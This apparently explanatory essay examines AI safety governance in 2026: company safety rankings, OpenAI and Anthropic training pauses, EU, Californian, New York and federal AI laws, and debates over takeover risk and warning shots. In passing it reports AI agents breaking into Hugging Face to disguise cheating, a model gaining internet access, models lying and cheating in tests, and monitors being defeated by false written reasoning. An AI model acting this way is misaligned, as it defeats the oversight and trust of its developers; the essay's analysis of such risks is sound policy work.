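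A company that scores zero may have security measures that it keeps secret. A company with weak measures could also score well by publishing the right documents. OpenAI led this ranking a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The scores are better evidence of openness than of safety, though openness helps outsiders find faults.

The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, relies more on expert judgement. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The table gives the overall grades from the first three editions, on the American scale from A to F.

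| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− |

Most companies improved, which suggests that good practices spread. But the institute changed its indicators between editions, so small changes in grade mean little. It also campaigns for stricter control of AI and may expect more than others would. The gap between the top three and everyone else is large enough to take seriously. No company got better than a D in December 2025 for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very capable AI.

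### Pauses

In 2026, two of the top three companies did more than most frameworks had led people to expect by stopping some of their own work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, and moved staff to safety and security. Its largest planned training run was still on hold eight days later, when it published its report on Hugging Face.

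The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 25 September, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models, The Straits Times reported. The company later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access, and that the pause had ended on 1 October. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

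These measures are stricter than August's, so OpenAI did learn from its second failure, but the first had not led it to adopt them. Cutting off the internet was an obvious precaution after July, though it makes research slower and less convenient.

Anthropic's pause was different because the company acted in anticipation of problems, not in response to an incident. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable AI.

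The delay may not achieve much by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments in the meantime.

A company that pauses also loses time to its competitors, so they have little reason to copy it. Nvidia's tools have spread more easily because they let customers use agents with less worry. Nvidia also benefits, because more security against rogue agents would increase demand for chips, as Hong (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*. OpenAI responded to the break-in with new rules within six weeks and Nvidia offered a product within eleven, whereas carmakers took decades to fit airbags to every car.

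Even a developer that adopts every safeguard can apply them only to the models it controls. In its August account, OpenAI predicted that other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads one of those open-source models can run it without a container or a monitor.

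## Are AI laws arriving in time?

Huang and Gates both count regulation among the ways society will make AI safe. A law can bind developers that would not adopt a safeguard by choice. By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that cover frontier models, while the US government had only a voluntary arrangement.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main requirements | From | Maximum penalty |
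| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; safety measures for the most advanced models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
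| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Register; publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| US executive order | Frontier developers that agree to take part | Give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before release | June 2026, with details settled in August | None |

### The European Union

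The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines.

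The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models later (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission could not enforce that chapter until 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the act.

The rules for high-risk uses take effect later still. Most were due in August 2026 and the rest a year later, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. The Commission requested them in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

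Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment "more cosmetic than real" and writes that it only gave Brussels more time. She mainly objects that the act demands too much, so applying the same rules sooner would not satisfy her.

The Commission has considerable new powers to demand documents, test models and ask for access to them, though the unit that does this has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model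 recall").

These powers may not cover what went wrong in July. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act applies to models that escape from a test. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research model.

The Commission is nonetheless asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from campaigners and researchers, who warn that the act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves and want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

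### California and New York

California's law requires large developers to have a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. Each developer still decides what goes in its framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

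SB 53 also covers some of what happens before release. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. If employees who work on these risks report a serious danger to the authorities, their employer may not punish them.

Even so, SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the July break-in. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A cyberattack that a model carries out without human supervision counts if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue either way about whether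 this covers agents that attacked another company to disguise their cheating. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but a more secretive developer might have had a legal excuse not to.

Airlines learn a great deal from near misses, but these definitions exclude most near misses in AI. The reports that are filed will stay private. California will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that New York's reports are exempt from its public records law too. Secrecy can protect a developer whose weakness can still be exploited, but it makes it harder for other developers to learn from the failure.

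New York's law goes further than California's by requiring large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, however, a developer does not have to show that its product is safe.

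New York is still hiring people to enforce its RAISE Act. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, six weeks before the law takes effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

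State fines are tiny for the largest companies. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million, which the same company would take in about every 26 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit by the state would be bad publicity. An earlier text of New York's law, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed larger fines of up to $10 million for a violation.

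### The federal government

President Trump's June 2026 order asks developers to let the government assess new models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). It gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials settled the details in August but had still not published them in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not judge the tests.

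The government can still intervene without a new law, as it did that same June when it placed temporary controls on Anthropic's most powerful models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considers this a one-off, according to Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex*, but developers and the public have little way of knowing when he might change his mind.

Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models by early December, but members and companies had proposed several. One of the strictest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a government testing programme before deploying them, and would fine developers that refuse at least $1 million a day.

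Anthropic circulated a milder draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under this draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than legislation already before Congress (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

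Neither proposal has a starting date. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

### Waiting for actual harm

Lawmakers face the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive because businesses and habits depend on the technology. To show how hard it is to foresee harms, Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

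AI is already getting harder to change. Huang said in September that Nvidia would invest nearly $1 trillion in American infrastructure this year, according to The Standard. People who have paid for data centres have a reason to fight any later rule that would reduce demand for those centres. Hospitals and banks are also building their work around AI models, and no law can recall every copy of a downloaded model.

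Huang wants governments to wait for evidence. In the same speech, he urged them to avoid rules about "theoretical harms" and deal with real-world problems. In April he had warned of "premature regulation", according to Stanford University's *Political and industry leaders explore AI's future* (2026). He dismissed the idea that AI will end humanity as "complete nonsense" in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*.

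His rule would avoid the mistake about dust, but it also means that people have to be hurt before anyone starts writing a law. How much harm they suffer in the meantime depends on how fast it grows. Suppose a law takes three years to write and bring into force. If a new kind of AI fraud costs victims $1 billion in its first year and doubles every year, they lose $7 billion before the law starts. Without a law, they would lose $1,023 billion over ten years, so even a late law could prevent almost all of the losses if it worked perfectly.

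Waiting is much worse if the harm is one attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design. A law that comes three years after the deaths can help only with the next attack. If a harm is sudden, a rule against regulating it while it is still theoretical means accepting the first disaster.

Huang applies his rule inconsistently, but his exception is sensible. He wants self-driving cars to pass a driving test, which would keep a car that failed off the road before it had hit anyone. People don't call that harm theoretical, because they know how cars crash. So Huang, like Wildavsky, accepts acting in advance when a danger is well understood, and the dispute is about how much evidence is enough. A test showing that a model can carry out a long cyberattack is evidence even if nobody has yet been attacked. By the time Huang spoke in September, OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, so harm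 from rogue agents was no longer theoretical.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and some of the new laws follow this advice. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, which matters because developers may soon train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Reporting duties are also fairly cheap, and they give lawmakers some of the knowledge that Collingridge said they lack at the start. But a report can't stop a sudden disaster. Somebody would need the power to block a model and a reason to use that power beforehand.

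### Do the optimists oppose the rules they predict?

Huang was speaking at a meeting of G20 ministers on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Lutnick had invited Huang, Altman, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, to join him on stage. The American hosts wanted light rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, said they aimed to persuade members to write rules only for "novel" situations rather than entirely new regulations for AI.

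Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* reports that the administration hoped ministers would sign the "Carolina Principles", a pact to leave AI largely unregulated. Huang supported the hosts most clearly, saying that companies should "take it upon themselves to develop the technology safely" and that the worst outcome for a country was to be left behind. Altman called adopting AI "non-negotiable", though he said OpenAI wanted enough constraints on its systems to avoid catastrophic risks. Brown praised Trump's argument that communities are wrong to oppose data centres.

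Three months earlier, Huang had said that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards. The two views are consistent if he wants rules only for finished products. But the rules he predicts will exist only if someone writes them, and he was asking the people who could do that to hold back.

Industry groups have also worked to limit specific laws. The California State Assembly recorded that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the SB 53 bill and that three other business groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, though Anthropic supported it. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* points out that earlier proposals in California would have required independent audits and a "kill switch" for some AI, but the final law has neither.

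AI companies and their executives also spend money on elections. OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped finance Leading the Future, an anti-regulation fund, and in 2025 Zuckerberg's company, Meta, set up funds to support state candidates friendly to AI. Brockman spent his own money, so his donations don't establish what Altman thinks.

The industry's campaign spending seems to have achieved little. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterm elections and that groups favouring AI safety did well. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

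AI may not have decided many votes. Transformer saw little sign that it had, outside some local races and ballot measures. But a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises cites voter surveys indicating that worries about AI and data centres contributed to the Democrats' victory.

Huang opposes some of the regulation his prediction seems to depend on, and so do organisations funded by Zuckerberg's company. Altman's position is less clear, since he has called for a slower pace and outside testing. Gates openly wants more regulation.

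### The case against early rules

The executives can reply that opposing a bad rule is different from opposing all rules. Huang would leave medical AI to medical regulators and cars to road regulators, because those regulators know the dangers. People harmed by a product can already sue its maker, and courts don't have to predict the harm. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make it clearer that people can sue AI developers for such harm.

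The European Commission's *AI Act* calls existing law "insufficient" for AI, partly because it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision. Someone rejected for a job by an AI system may be unable to show that the decision was unfair. Rules for each application also would not have applied to OpenAI's agents that escaped during a test in July, because they were not part of any medical device or car. Liability cannot cover the largest disasters either.

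Early rules can also protect large companies from competition. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for one with $50 million. Huang told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". He didn't name any, but Axios noted that critics say the same about the safety campaigns of Anthropic and OpenAI.

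California and New York reduce this problem by placing most duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but this means a small company could train a dangerous model under much lighter rules. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Europe provides good evidence for the complaint that early rules fit badly. Lawmakers there had to add general-purpose models to a proposal that was only a few years old, then had to postpone other rules because the standards weren't ready. California avoided some of these problems by requiring less, and its law took effect less than a year after its sponsor introduced it.

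Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, replied to Huang at Stanford in April that well-written regulation could make American AI "the safest, the best". Most people would agree in principle, but Huang has yet to describe a good rule for frontier models.

### Insiders who want stricter rules

Many people who build frontier models have asked for more than their industry's lobbyists would accept. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted the break-in at Hugging Face. The signatories asked for the means to slow down. Governments and companies would need those means before they could agree to slow down and check that others had done so.

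Many of these employees probably own shares in their companies and could lose money if progress slowed. That makes the letter more persuasive than a similar request from a competitor, although a rule that slows every company equally would cost the employees less than a pause by their employer alone.

In November, Amodei set out a more detailed plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

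David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic already employs many safety staff and works with outside testers, so mandatory assessments would probably cost it less than they would a new competitor. Sacks has further reason for suspicion in Anthropic's October draft, which would have overridden some state laws and made it hard for the government to block a model.

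The power to block training is much harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic trains some of the most capable models in the world, so it would be among the first companies the government might stop. The waiting period would also mainly delay the leading developers, giving others time to catch up. Sacks could still be right about other parts of the plan, and Congress could test his claim by keeping the blocking power and dropping the override of state laws.

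Timing is also a problem. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January 2027, the same month the new Congress meets. Even California, which moved quickly, took almost a year to bring a much less demanding law into force.

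## Can trial and error work if AI moves fast and one failure could be irreversible?

A law passed after a disaster can still prevent the next one, as long as society survives the first. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody would survive the failure of a sufficiently capable AI. The "it" in the title is superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at almost every mental task.

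### One try at the system that matters

Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, explains why he and Soares think safe practice runs don't solve the problem. Developers can watch an AI fail, correct it and try again only until it becomes able to defeat them. After that point, an AI that wanted to could kill everyone or stop anyone from correcting it. Researchers can test their methods only on weaker systems, but the methods have to work the first time on stronger ones.

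An AI that behaves well in a test may not behave well once it is stronger, because it will have different options. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country and first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople are watching and can still get rid of him, but that is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

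Researchers could trick an AI into thinking it had a chance to take over and see what it did, but this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. They could also study the AI's internal workings to predict how it would behave with more power, but that prediction would depend on an untested theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more capable. Even a theory that has worked well can fail under new conditions. Newton's physics made excellent predictions for two centuries, yet it gives wrong answers near the speed of light. The early hints of its limits were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

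Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers, such as the designers of space probes, sometimes succeed on the first try when they thoroughly understand what they are building. They think nobody understands AI nearly that well, so they want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence.

Their argument shows that tests on weak systems can't prove a strong one safe, but it doesn't establish how likely a disaster is. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply from someone who considers an AI takeover plausible, rejects Yudkowsky's view that a takeover is more than 98 percent likely.

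Practice runs are also more useful than the story of Bob suggests. If he steals from the town, nobody will put him in charge of the country. And if AI improves in small steps, the first system that could defeat its makers may differ only slightly from the last one that couldn't, so the same methods are more likely to work on both. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a small gain in ability can open up a new option, just as Bob has options in the capital that he didn't have in the town, even though he is the same man.

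### How the risk adds up

Even people who reject Yudkowsky's estimate can have reason to worry, because small yearly risks accumulate, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 1 percent a year, the chance of one within 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent.

Learning greatly lowers the total chance if it starts early. In the table, "halving every decade" means the yearly chance stays the same for ten years, then drops to half that for the next ten, and so on.

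| Yearly chance of irreversible failure | Chance that it ever happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1% forever | 100%, including 39% in the first 50 years |
| 1%, halving every decade | 18% |
| 1% for 50 years, then halving every decade | 45% |
| 10%, halving every year | 19% |
| 10%, halving every decade | 87% |

If a 1 percent annual risk halves every decade, the total risk over all future years is 18 percent, and more than half of it falls in the first ten years, before any learning has taken effect. If the halving starts 40 years later, the total rises to 45 percent.

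The two rows that start at 10 percent assume that faster progress makes each year ten times as dangerous. In this calculation, the total chance of failure barely changes if people also learn ten times as fast, but failure becomes very likely if they keep learning at the old pace. Learning may lag because legislatures, courts and hospitals are hard to speed up. Nobody knows the true yearly chance of failure. And since nobody can learn from an irreversible failure itself, every halving of that chance has to come from tests or smaller failures.

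Society may be able to recover from a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe from the chance of never recovering from it. If a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening and people would recover in nine cases out of ten, the chance of permanent loss by this route is 1 percent. Food stocks and backup power could lower that figure by making recovery more likely, even if AI became no safer.

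They would do nothing about another route that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can't realistically take them back. That could happen without any disaster, so there might never be a clear failure to learn from.

### When many people could cause the disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that acts on its own. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead considered what people might do with a powerful technology. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

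Bostrom hypothesizes that if invention continues, some technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless society changes in basic ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need all countries to cooperate, and at least a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs require plutonium or enriched uranium, but nobody knew that before doing the research.

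The chance of an attack depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each person able to make such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. If 10,000 people can make it, the yearly chance of an attack is about 1 percent. If AI gives a million people the ability, the chance rises to 63 percent. Trial and error is little help when one attack is enough to destroy society.

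Bostrom considered remedies as drastic as surveillance of everyone and more effective global government, and acknowledged that these could lead to tyranny. But how dangerous a technology is also depends on the defences around it. For example, a model that can design a pathogen is less dangerous if every DNA supplier checks the orders it receives.

### Could safety measures make the fall worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that preventing failures can backfire. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would climb higher before falling and die instead of breaking a few bones.

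The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument implies that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors find this conclusion highly implausible too, and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising the instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later.

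An optimist would reject the premise that failure is certain, because safeguards might improve faster than the dangers grow. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safeguards will improve that fast.

Every safeguard depends on fallible people, regulators, computer code or physical switches, and these bottlenecks limit how reliable it can be. Backups can make a whole system far more reliable than any single part, as they do in an airliner. But this works only if the backups don't share a weakness, and AI safeguards may share one. For example, if several monitors all rely on a model writing down its reasoning honestly, a model that writes down false reasoning can defeat them all.

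Another is what they call the perfection barrier, the idea that safety needs precision and damage does not, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is far harder than hitting the wall. This is often true, but encryption is a counterexample, because each extra digit in a binary key adds almost no work for the defender and doubles the number of keys an attacker must try (though a flaw in the mathematics can let the attacker avoid trying them). Killing everyone is not easy either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so some would probably survive even an enormous disaster unless something worked against them deliberately or in many ways at once.

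Their last reason is that the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate. Even if AI is as useful for protection as for harm, danger will sometimes exceed safety by chance, and the later this happens, the more damage it will do. Suppose chance shifts the balance each year, independently of other years and following a bell curve. If the two are level on average, danger will be ahead in about half of all years. If safety's average lead is three times the standard deviation of these shifts, the chance that danger gets ahead at least once in 50 years is about 6.5 percent. With a lead of four standard deviations, it is about 0.2 percent. Fluctuation is therefore a good reason to want a wide margin of safety, but it doesn't make failure certain.

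A larger weakness of the climbing comparison is that a climber who falls starts again from the ground, whereas developers keep their models, chips and knowledge after an AI accident. An early failure therefore prevents a later, worse one only if people stop because of it or learn from it. Otherwise, refusing to make AI safer leads to both failures.

Cappelen and his co-authors still identify a real problem, because some safeguards work like chalk. If AI seems safer, they write, it will attract more money and become powerful sooner. A container that makes businesses comfortable with more capable agents could have this effect. A limit on how capable models may become would not, and Cappelen and his co-authors mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. They also accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because handles help a climber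 up and give her something to grab when she falls. Hospital generators and tested backups of important data are safeguards of this kind.

### Does slow adoption give society time?

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave perhaps the best-known reply to the fear of superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around it. AI looked similar when they wrote. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

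They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm. One AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They argue that an organisation will let AI make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at minor ones, so a robot that shoplifts when sent to buy paperclips would not be given that responsibility. Any system trusted with important decisions would still face access limits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the controls that banks and other institutions already use.

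Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They also reject attempts to put a probability on it, because there is no good reference class or precise model to base one on. Like Wildavsky, they prefer resilience to prevention. They argue that if only a few companies are allowed to have powerful AI, many products will depend on the same models and share their weaknesses.

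Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that Bob would also behave well in minor jobs to get a bigger one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a model's internals and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. They may be right, but the UK AI Security Institute's finding that newer models are harder to monitor is evidence against their view for now.

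The economy has so far behaved much as they predicted. In May 2026, when American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 percent, the journalist Derek Thompson praised their essay as a guide to AI's economic effects. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, largely accepts the claim about jobs. It disputes their predictions that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

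The 2025 essay's claim about speed is weaker inside AI companies, which adopt AI quickly. Anthropic says that Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development. The essay also held that risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it, but several of the 2026 break-ins happened while companies were testing models and did not depend on adoption by organizations such as hospitals or banks.

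Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that attackers don't wait for slow organisations either. Writing in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, they said that models available to the public were at most a few months behind the best ones. They see this as another reason for resilience, because restrictions that gain only a few months will have to become ever more intrusive to keep working. But they called the government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and expected schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. The defence they recommend may well be the right one, but most of it doesn't exist yet.

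Narayanan also seems less certain than he was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He once told the technology publisher O'Reilly that it would be no exception to the pattern of slow change. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said his framework holds "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs, though he was not very worried about it.

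In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. They have founded a research group that will measure progress towards AI self-improvement, among other things. In the group's first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This suggests that people still matter in AI research. But the exception Narayanan now allows is the case that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

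### Do smaller failures lead to action?

Many optimists expect weaker AI systems to fail first, giving everyone a warning. A comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a plausible reason. An AI with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful rivals to appear later. Nine times out of ten, people would have a failed takeover to learn from. The comment adds that people would still be in a new situation when facing an AI almost certain to succeed.

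Yudkowsky and Soares are doubtful. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. When they wrote this in August 2025, AI models had already lied, cheated on coding tasks and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and they described the world's response as "a collective shrug". People could always say that the test was artificial or that the model rarely behaved that way. The writer Gwern similarly argues that a "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw, and that what alarms one person may look like a minor bug to another. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a weak AI's attempt at harm may even seem endearing, like a threat from a small child.

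A warning also helps more if someone can find the cause. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, engineers identified probable causes, including damaged wiring, flammable materials and a pure oxygen atmosphere. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI companies simply retrain a misbehaving model until it misbehaves less often. This fairly describes much past practice, though the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in partly explained why the agents attacked.

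*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions under which a warning would lead to effective action. The warning must come early enough and be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame it on AI and turn against further AI development as a result, and someone must have a suitable policy ready.

How much attention a cyberattack gets depends heavily on how vivid its effects are. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 a ransomware attack led an American company, Colonial Pipeline, to stop pumping fuel. Drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved, although the hackers had not accessed the pipeline's controls.

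If someone used AI to start a pandemic, the harm would be vivid, but investigators might never prove AI's part in it, since they still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. People might also want more AI, to develop vaccines. Covid caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. The essay's authors already want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. They count a response as effective only if it reduces the risk of extinction, so a new law on hospital security would not qualify, even if it saved many lives.

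The events of 2026 are a better test than the laboratory incidents. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence.

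Public alarm of this kind can fade. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one wave of alarm a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. No general pause followed that letter. This time, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, so the response is no longer "a collective shrug". But the pauses were short, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. If Hubinger's estimate is right, it would justify a much stronger response.

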